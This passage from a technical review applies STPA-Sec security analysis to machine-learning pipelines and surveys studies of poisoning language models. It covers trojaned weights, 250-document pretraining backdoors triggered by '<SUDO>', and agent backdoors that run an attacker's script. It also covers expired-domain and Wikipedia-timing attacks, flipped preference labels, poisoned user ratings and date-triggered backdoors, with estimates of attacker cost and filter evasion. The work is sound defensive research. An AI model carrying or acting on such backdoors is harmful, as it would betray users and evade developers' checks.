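According to the interviews, developers usually build on other people's models and datasets and do not always know how those were made. One interviewee asked how anyone could tell whether somebody had manipulated a downloaded model's weights. Another answered "I think nobody has asked me that yet" when asked whether their organisation measured the security of its AI systems.

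Shukla and colleagues warn managers not to assume that a popular library is secure, or that an earlier approval means a library is still secure after an update. An attacker who takes over a widely used library benefits from both assumptions. In STPA-Sec, the resulting UCA could be "The training engineer loads the current version of a package when reviewers have approved only an earlier one." The matching constraint would attach each approval to an exact file, identified by its checksum, rather than to the package's name.

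The interviews also suggest that feedback from a system in use can be hard to interpret. People buy these systems to find patterns they would not have found themselves, so a surprising output may be a discovery, a malfunction or the result of an attack. One interviewee compared the problem to a faulty GPS receiver, which a person can check against other sensors or a paper map, and admitted that their own system had no such check yet.

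Twenty interviews from more than five years ago are weak evidence of how common these beliefs are today. They are more useful as a source of candidate scenarios, because analysts rarely hear developers describe what they assume without checking.

### Controls on a downloaded model

Crombie and Byrne (2023) give a more detailed example in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, though they used ordinary STPA, not STPA-Sec. They analysed an internal system at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises on space programmes. The system searches managers' weekly reports for problems that could affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch bases.

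The system has two models. The first, the open-source XLNet, judges whether a paragraph is negative in tone, and the system's developers fine-tuned it on human-labelled reports. The second compares the negative passages across customers and sends those with a similarity score of at least 65% to a person for review.

Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures, at least one of which treats training as the controlled process. In it, the model developer sets the criteria for tuning, receives the training results and forms a belief about the false positive rate achieved. The analysis produced 69 loss scenarios that involve a UCA and 86 that do not, so an analyst who stopped at the UCAs would have missed more than half. In those 86, a sound command is carried out badly or not at all, or the process itself goes wrong.

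This work produced over 100 proposed mitigations. Many are ordinary good management practices, such as peer reviews, access controls and a maintenance plan. Those specific to AI include choosing appropriate training data, reviewing test data against the system's requirements and monitoring what goes into the model.

One of the eight hazards is "Backdoor malware in open-source NLP models" (NLP is natural language processing). The corresponding constraint is to scan the model for security problems and monitor the system, and a cybersecurity requirement on acquiring and using models is meant to enforce it. The hazard's wording does not distinguish malicious code in a model file, which a scan may find, from trojaned weights, which a scan would probably miss.

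Crombie and Byrne do not follow trojaned weights through their control loop, but an example shows how such weights could lead to a loss. Suppose the downloaded model classifies any paragraph that mentions a certain supplier as positive, and still does so after further training. The developer tests the model on 200 known risks, two of which involve the supplier. Missing both lowers the detection rate by one percentage point, so the model can still meet its target. The developer stops tuning, and the company overlooks a real problem with that supplier, which is one of the losses that Crombie and Byrne set out to prevent.

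The developer wrongly believes that a good average detection rate means good detection everywhere. Having people read a random sample of the reports the model passed over would give the developer feedback from outside the test set. But a small sample could easily miss a rare trigger, so the company would still need a rule about whose weights it accepts.

### Analyses that begin after training

Crombie and Byrne also began an STPA of a system that finds faint objects in infrared images. They concentrated on technical faults in the architecture and paid less attention to development. Most security analysts have made a similar choice, partly for practical reasons.

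Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) use STPA-Sec in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* and place the lifecycle failures that DeepSTPA covers "beyond our scope". They acknowledge that attackers can poison training data or change a model's parameters through a compromised configuration file. But they study false data sent to a finished model, such as an altered glucose meter reading, because they consider these attacks the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect.

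The first half of that claim is plausible. In earlier work, the same group examined 15 medical devices with machine-learning components and found 11 of them susceptible to false data, often through equipment made by another company. The second half is harder to accept, because a patient can check a suspicious glucose reading with another meter, but a backdoor has no noticeable effect until somebody uses the trigger.

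Mitra and colleagues note that 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists data poisoning among the risks for AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer that analysed only false readings would therefore need a separate analysis of how it, or its supplier, obtained the training data.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool, SAMD, to automate this kind of analysis. For each technology in a device, SAMD searches a public database of known vulnerabilities and takes the ten most recent records. A language model then discards irrelevant records and describes the steps of possible attacks. In trials on five devices, 63.2% of the vulnerabilities retrieved were relevant, and a language model acting as judge rated the attack steps 95.3% accurate. Neither figure measures how many attacks the tool missed. The database records flaws in products such as operating systems and radio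 protocols, so it would not normally include a poisoned dataset or a careless labelling contractor, and pipeline analysts have no equivalent database to search for such problems.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which studies how people might lose control of AI systems rather than how those systems are attacked, also considers only the operating phase. It leaves systems that modify their own training process for later work.

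The drone exercise is the most striking case because Walsh and colleagues had named poisoned training data as a threat, but the attackers left it out of their list. The only similar-sounding entry, "memory-poisoning", refers to false alarms fed to the software agent during a mission.

The attackers' method probably explains the omission. They did not know the real design, so they worked out what any surveillance drone must do and identified five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising what to report. All five existed in the defenders' system. This list is a good guide to attacks on a drone in flight, but it leaves out the people who labelled the training images. The lack of training attacks is therefore no evidence that such attacks would be difficult or unlikely.

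One of the exercise's UCAs is that the drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present. The attackers proposed to cause this by dressing as friendly troops or wearing printed patches designed to confuse the vision model. An analyst could add an attack on the development pipeline that leads to the same UCA, in which an intruder gets into the labelling system months earlier and marks people carrying a certain rucksack as background.

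The defenders' tag system for recognising friendly forces defeated the disguise. It would not help against the rucksack, because the vision model would never report a person for the system to check. A separate heat sensor might help against both the rucksack and the printed patch. But only an analysis that includes the labelling lead can produce the constraint that a second person must check changes to labels.

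### How much one exercise can establish

Walsh and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 attacks relevant to the defenders' system. Of the 21, three succeeded, seven succeeded in part and 11 failed. The defenders had anticipated ten of the attacks, but the published totals do not show which of those ten failed, so it is unclear whether anticipating an attack helped to stop it.

The totals do not show whether foreseeing an attack helped the defenders stop it. The ten attacks that at least partly succeeded could all be ones the defenders had not foreseen, which would mean that STPA-Sec helped a great deal, or they could be exactly the ones the defenders had foreseen, which would mean that foresight did not help. The examples in the slides favour the first reading, because the disguise failed against a prepared defence, while the diversion with ambiguous signals succeeded where the defenders had no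 countermeasure. A table that matched each attack's outcome with whether the defenders had foreseen it would answer the question.

The sample is also small. The 21 attacks were not drawn at random from all possible attacks, but even if they had been, the true share of unforeseen attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 72%. No other team defended the same system with a different method, so the exercise cannot show whether STPA-Sec did better than an experienced group brainstorming informally. The results also rest partly on judgement, since the slides leave the outcome of the printed patches to practical tests.

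However, one exercise is enough to show that a competent analysis can have gaps. The defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable, although identifying hazards does not require knowing the attacker's techniques. They also put death and injury at the top of their list of losses, while the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. If those orders reflect priorities, a defender who spends a limited budget in list order may be protecting what this attacker least wanted to target.

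A version for machine-learning pipelines would have to give the attackers a way to interfere with development, such as permission to publish a dataset that the defenders might download. Otherwise the attackers are likely to attack the finished product again.

### Data flows and secrecy

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner criticise STPA-Sec in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) on grounds that matter more for a pipeline than for a vehicle. According to the summary in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), they argue that the original method lacks guidance on deliberately caused scenarios, leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to process control, and cannot cover properties such as confidentiality.

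The complaint about guidance is somewhat weaker than it was. Schmittner and colleagues themselves suggested prompts such as tampered feedback and deliberate congestion of a feedback channel, and the 2018 handbook includes questions about adversaries. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) credits another variant, STPA-SafeSec by Friedberg and colleagues, with adding guidance on security causes and losses unrelated to safety.

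The order of the safety and security analyses may also matter. Analysts who combine STPA with STPA-Sec usually consider attackers only after the safety analysis has fixed the list of control actions. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) examines whether the combination can be improved, for instance by doing the security analysis first. In a machine-learning pipeline, an analyst who has thought only about accidents may never list "revoke a stolen signing key" as a control action, and the later steps would then not cover what happens when nobody revokes it.

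The objection about data is the most serious for machine learning. In the third step, the analyst examines only control actions and skips the other data flows in the diagram. For example, a script might copy an approved dataset to the training computers every night. Nobody makes a decision when it runs, so the copying may not be listed as a control action. If an attacker changes the files on the way, the data team's approval was sound but did not take effect, and the analyst has to think of this possibility unaided in the fourth step.

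The data-flow extension was designed to address this problem, and its peer-reviewed version, *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, works through one case with both the original and the adapted method. Some evidence also suggests that the two viewpoints find different things. The *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* describes a study in which Wei and Madnick analysed wireless software updates for cars with STPA-Sec and with CHASSIS, a method based on information flows and possible misuse. STPA-Sec found more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. A team analysing a pipeline can borrow from both by listing every transfer of data or weights and asking who admits each item and who compares it with the original on arrival.

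STPA-Sec can cover confidentiality. Both teams in the drone exercise listed the loss of sensitive information, and Crombie and Byrne derived access controls from a hazard about the disclosure of confidential reports. But secrecy fits the method awkwardly, because someone who copies a company's weights changes nothing in the pipeline. Every command takes effect, all the feedback is true and the model behaves as before. To find this theft, the analyst has to treat permission to read the weights as a separate control action, with a UCA such as "The registry administrator leaves an account's read access in place after its owner has moved to another project."

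## Poisoned documents in pretraining data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text largely from the public web. This text is an obvious target for poisoning because the data team cannot read all of it.

Earlier studies of this attack assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe because they train on more text, so an attacker has to supply more poisoned text. To poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment below.

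### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

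Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The team measured this by giving each model the openings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. At the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

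The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

The same pattern held for a different behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, even when the researchers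 increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The main experiment provides little evidence about more harmful behaviour. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether complex behaviours need more data. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The team also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, bypassing any filters, and they do not claim to have shown a complete attack that survives the further training a model receives before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

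### Evidence from 2026

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment, but some later work is relevant to it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model favoured that company in new sentences.

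Their training budgets allow a rough comparison between the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data. In the model with 65 million parameters, a poisoned share of 0.01% (about 260,000 tokens) raised the preference by 9.5 percentage points. In the model with 709 million parameters, a share of 0.001% (about 284,000 tokens) raised it by 11.1 points. A tenfold smaller share therefore had about the same effect when the number of poisoned tokens was similar. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding, and for a behaviour that an attacker might actually want. But it is a single comparison between models that had no instruction training, and the poison consisted of 40 short texts repeated many times.

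A more dangerous behaviour may need many more documents. In Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the models became agents that type commands into a terminal. The backdoor was meant to make them download and run a script from the attacker's address. Because the attacker could rewrite the script at any time, one memorised command would give lasting control.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained a certain company's name in a file path. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate averaged 10.5% over three runs.

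Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison with the rare string, in one run each. The model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents gave the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run at the full amount. The attack therefore seldom worked, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish experiment. Part of the difference between the two experiments may come from timing, since Hu and colleagues tested their agents after all the later training, while Souly and colleagues tested models without it. Every dataset was also the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and their effects cannot be separated. The team did not test the company's name, the more effective trigger, at the lower doses.

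### Whether an outsider can place the text

An attacker still has to get the documents into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do so.

The first attack exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Partly because of copyright and storage costs, the maintainers of several large image collections publish only addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they examined. In a local simulation, they replaced 1,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, and the trained model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of trials.

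The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and logged the incoming requests. More than 800 downloads in six months would have been vulnerable to the attack. They searched two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already carried it out.

The second attack targets Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many training sets use official copies of the encyclopedia. The program that made these copies visited English articles in a predictable order on the 1st and 20th of each month. An attacker could edit an article just before its turn, and the copy would keep the edit even if an editor reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

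Some maintainers responded to the first attack by publishing a SHA-256 hash for each image, a checksum that changes if the file changes at all. By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets had these hashes, and the most popular download program had gained an option to check them. However, three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

By 2026, researchers had moved beyond a few known datasets to study the open web and whether planted text survives filtering. Graf and colleagues studied attacks through public comments, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They simulated the attack on stored copies to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of one open data pipeline. Multiplying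 these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page gets text into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of them have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times, which an automated program could easily do.

However, 6,500 comments may not be enough to install the SUDO backdoor. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words inside otherwise normal pages, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish attack is therefore among the easiest to remove, although it has the best evidence that a small,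 fixed number of documents is enough.

### The data team's unsafe control action

None of these studies uses STPA-Sec. Applied to their findings, the method gives this unsafe control action:

*The data team admits a crawl to the training set when nobody has compared its contents with the copy that reviewers saw.* [H-1]

As with the unverified base weights, the context is something the team can check when it makes the decision.

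Two false beliefs in the team's process model could lead to this action: that a web address still returns what it returned during review, and that a tiny share of bad data is harmless. The second belief helps explain why nobody corrects the first. Comparing the current content with what was reviewed takes time and discards data, which seems pointless if a few bad pages cannot matter.

The second belief is reasonable as far as random errors and average quality are concerned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share of its data grows. They found approximately

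Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity compared with a clean model, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and on how long it has trained. As ε approaches zero, so does Δ. A team that watches only average quality would therefore expect to see almost nothing from 250 documents.

A model can contain a backdoor and still score normally on standard benchmarks. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on eight of them, and every score was within one percentage point of the original model's. The data team can easily mistake such scores for evidence that the data is safe.

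In one loss scenario, a domain lapses after a dataset's maintainers review its pages. An attacker buys the domain and serves documents that link a company's file paths to a malicious command. The data team downloads the documents, the evaluation team doesn't happen to test the model with such a path, and the deployment lead releases the model as a coding agent. Months later, an employee of that company asks the agent to set up a server, and the agent runs the attacker's script, which copies confidential files. This scenario combines findings from separate studies, and nobody has demonstrated the whole chain.

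The feedback can also exist without reaching the decision. Two older face datasets already included hashes when Carlini and colleagues examined them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked the hashes. A user could have believed that the hashes protected the download when the script did not check them.

Comparison does not protect against a page that was poisoned before anyone reviewed it. That case requires a separate entry: "The data team admits a source when strangers can write to its pages and nobody has examined what they wrote." In this case, the team might rely on reviewers who read a random sample.

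### What a random sample can find

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a dataset of 200 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random. One document in 800,000 is poisoned, so the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/800,000)^10,000 ≈ 1.2%

For a 95% chance, the reviewers would have to read about 2.4 million documents. At one minute each, that is 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

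Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer recognises every poisoned document on sight. If they recognise only half, the required sample roughly doubles. Finding one poisoned document also leaves the other 249 in place, unless it gives the team something to search for.

A clean sample is therefore easy to misread. If 10,000 random documents contain nothing suspicious, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 60,000 of the 200 million are poisoned. That limit may be low enough to rule out a serious loss of average quality, but it is 240 times the 250 documents that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor.

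Targeted filtering can do better because poisoned documents usually have something in common. Gibberish is easy to detect automatically. A trigger may be a rare string that suddenly appears on unrelated sites, and poisoned pages may share a recent change of owner or a new block of comments. In a hypothetical example, a filter based on such signs flags 20,000 documents, including 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. One in 100 flagged documents is poisoned, so reviewers need to read only about 300 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned. The benefit depends on how well the signs match the attack.

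An attacker can try to avoid those signs. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software fix. Such documents are hard to filter by style, and a company's name in a file path is not a suspicious string. However, they all had to contain the same web address for the model to learn it, so a search for unfamiliar addresses that recur in installation commands might find them, along with many legitimate documents.

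Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document because so few are enough for an attack, but this seems too strict. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. The attacker could respond by planting 625 documents, of which 250 would get through. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need 25,000. An imperfect filter therefore forces the attacker to plant considerably more documents, at least until the attacker learns to write ones that pass it. The filters of open data pipelines are public, so an attacker can practise on them.

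### Constraints on data collection

*The data team must train only on files whose checksums match the copy that reviewers saw.* The simplest way to meet this constraint is to store a snapshot during review and train on that. Where copyright or cost prevents this, the team can record a SHA-256 hash of each item during review and discard any later download whose hash differs. This stops the expired-domain attack if the download program checks the hashes and nobody has altered the recorded list.

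A strict hash check can discard many harmless images because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes this check. No hash check helps if the page was already poisoned when the team took its snapshot.

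*The data team must not admit a publicly editable page until its moderators have had time to correct it.* Carlini and colleagues suggest that the curator freeze a copy, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By their figures, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors reverse on English Wikipedia from 50% to 90%. Visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours would also make it harder for an attacker to time a last-minute edit.

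A waiting period only helps if someone notices the edit. Obscure articles and smaller language editions have fewer editors, and a change that looks correct to a human reader may stay indefinitely. Most of the web has no moderators, so a malicious comment on an abandoned blog is as likely to be there after a month as after a day.

*The data team must not admit text from unverified contributors under the same rules as a site's own text.* Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs remove comments or filter them separately, and that developers compare successive crawls of a page to flag newly added material. The team could also limit how much text it accepts from any one account or newly transferred domain. This limit should be a number of documents, because a percentage would allow more poisoned documents as the dataset grew.

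Removing all comments would also remove useful discussion, and on a question-and-answer site nearly all the text comes from contributors. An attacker can get around the rule by publishing on many of their own websites or by posting from hundreds of accounts that look unrelated. The team would then need evidence about who controls each source, which is unavailable for much of the web.

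## Poisoned labels and preference feedback

A pretrained language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers and then on preferences. To collect preferences, they show annotators a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. An attacker among the annotators can poison the preference data just by choosing a harmful answer that a model has already written.

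### From a comparison to a reward

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

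Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose honest annotators always prefer the safe answer to one kind of prompt, and an attacker reverses a fraction e of the comparisons on it. If the reward model gives the safe answer a probability p of winning, its average training loss on these prompts is

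−(1 − e) ln p − e ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1 − e, so with enough data the learned preference approaches that value. The model learns a 90% preference for the safe answer if the attacker reverses 10% of the comparisons, and a 90% preference for the harmful answer if the attacker reverses 90% of them.

The effect of reversed labels depends on how common they are among prompts that the model can tell apart from the rest. If an attacker reversed 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, or 1%, and these were spread evenly, the preference for safe answers would fall from 100% to 99%. But if the attacker puts a rare word in all 1,000 prompts, and only 50 correctly labelled comparisons contain it, then 1,000 of the 1,050 comparisons with that word are reversed, about 95%. The model learns to prefer the harmful answer whenever the word appears. Its accuracy would fall by about one percentage point on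 a correctly labelled test set with the same mix of prompts, and would not fall at all on a test set without the word.

### A secret word in the preference data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested a preference-poisoning attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in the word SUDO and always picks the more harmful answer. The attacker aims to create a universal backdoor, so that anyone who adds SUDO to a request gets a harmful reply. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding the word to some prompts in a published Anthropic dataset and swapping the annotators' choices for those prompts.

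The table gives their results for the smaller reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the annotator's original choice higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without SUDO | Accuracy with SUDO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model that reversed all its ordinary judgements would score about 27% in the last column, so at 5% the reversal is nearly complete, though it does not show in the middle column.

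The backdoor was harder to pass on to the language model. After PPO, it appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. In reinforcement learning, the attacker controls neither the answers nor their scores. The language model has to produce harmful answers to triggered prompts by itself, often enough for the poisoned reward model to reinforce them. Poisoning 3% was enough with two passes of PPO instead of one. It was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, but the backdoor then rarely worked on other subjects.

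Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, both of which favour the attack. With different prompts, the trigger would not appear during reinforcement learning, so the reward model's error would probably have little effect.

### How much poison later experiments needed

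Rando and Tramèr started from models already fine-tuned on the poisoned conversations, but they reported that the attack also works without this step. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found otherwise with a newer model, Qwen3 1.7B, where poisoning even 5% of the reward model's data failed.

Poisoning only the earlier fine-tuning also failed, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. But the attack succeeded when the same trigger appeared in 2% of the refusal examples (90 of 4,500) and in 5% of the preference comparisons. A reviewer who tested each dataset's effect separately could therefore have approved both.

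Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, and the reward for an answer is how much more likely it has become since preference training began. The reversed labels therefore act directly on the model. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, reversing 2% of the comparisons was enough on its own, and reversing 1% or less was enough when about 22 refusal examples were also poisoned. However, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that models trained by DPO with 10% of pairs poisoned learned the planted preference but expressed it in only some of their answers.

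Models vary greatly in their vulnerability to poisoned preference data. For *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues trained 22 models using DPO, with 3% of the comparisons poisoned. The poison was meant to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Averaged over four subjects, this trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others, so a developer cannot rely on a model's size, or on tests of a different model, to judge its vulnerability.

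The choice of trigger also made a large difference. On Llama-3-8B, the trigger "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points, while "SUDO" raised them by 97. An attacker who chooses an inconspicuous phrase may therefore get a weaker backdoor. In another test, Fu and colleagues labelled the poisoned prompts with the years 2024 and 2025 and the clean ones with 2022 and 2023. The model was also less helpful on prompts labelled 2026 and 2027, years that did not appear in training. A backdoor like this could stay inactive throughout an evaluation and activate when the year changes.

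Making models mention Tesla required rewriting the answers, which most annotators cannot do. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change only the label. This annotator can reverse the preference labels on prompts that already mention a particular product or person, but cannot insert a secret word.

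*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates a minimum number of labels that an attacker must reverse in a simplified version of DPO. Reversing one label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. To reach a chosen target exactly, the attacker must therefore reverse at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels, where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the target. This favours attacks on rare subjects, where there are few honest comparisons to overcome.

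Training methods that tolerate wrong labels have given limited protection so far. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, one such method, rDPO, lowered the average success of an attack on helpfulness and harmlessness only from 30.0 to 28.6 points, probably because it is designed for errors scattered at random, whereas an attacker concentrates them. Newer proposals do not assume random errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as dependent on the content of the comparison, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses an adversary who can reverse a limited number of labels.

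### Ratings from ordinary users

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in a chat window. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can poison this feedback, even though it looks safer than paid annotation because users can only rate what the model wrote. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two supplied sentences, one of them false, and gives a thumbs-up whenever the model returns the false one. GPT-5 returned the false sentence in 43% of trials, so a strong model will follow such an instruction.

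Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, including 200 from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker included the question itself in the coin-flip prompt. With false financial news, about 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the share of false answers from 34% to 73%.

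A newer study concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for pretraining. Rando and Tramèr leaned towards share mattering more, because their attack worked less well with two passes over data that was 3% poisoned than with one pass over data that was 5% poisoned. But showing a model the same prompts twice is a poor substitute for showing it more distinct prompts, so the newer study is the better guide.

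Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly went back to its original answers. Even with 5,000 of the 10,000 examples poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. The effect was also much smaller when they trained with DPO.

The exception was computer code, where after 200 poisoned examples the model switched off a security check on web connections in 60% of open programming tasks. The researchers suggest that an attacker can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than replace something it knows. They tested only open models, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways outsiders cannot see.

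### When a model does the labelling

Developers often replace annotators with a language model judge because it is cheaper and faster. The Bradley-Terry calculation is the same whether a person or a model makes the choice. If an intruder edits the judge's instructions so that it favours insecure code for one software library, e can approach 1 for that library. A single judge may also label the whole dataset, in which case there are no labels from honest annotators to outweigh the bad ones, and running the judge again will probably repeat the error.

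A model can also pass on a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment, in which a teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers. A student model trained on the filtered lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

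According to Cloud and colleagues, the student and the teacher must share a base model for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with a direct test, which found no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) dispute this condition, claiming that their modified attack works whichever models produce the data and learn from it. Until others have tested that claim, using a different base model for the student is a useful precaution but not a guarantee.

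The original effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small trainable part (a LoRA). It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

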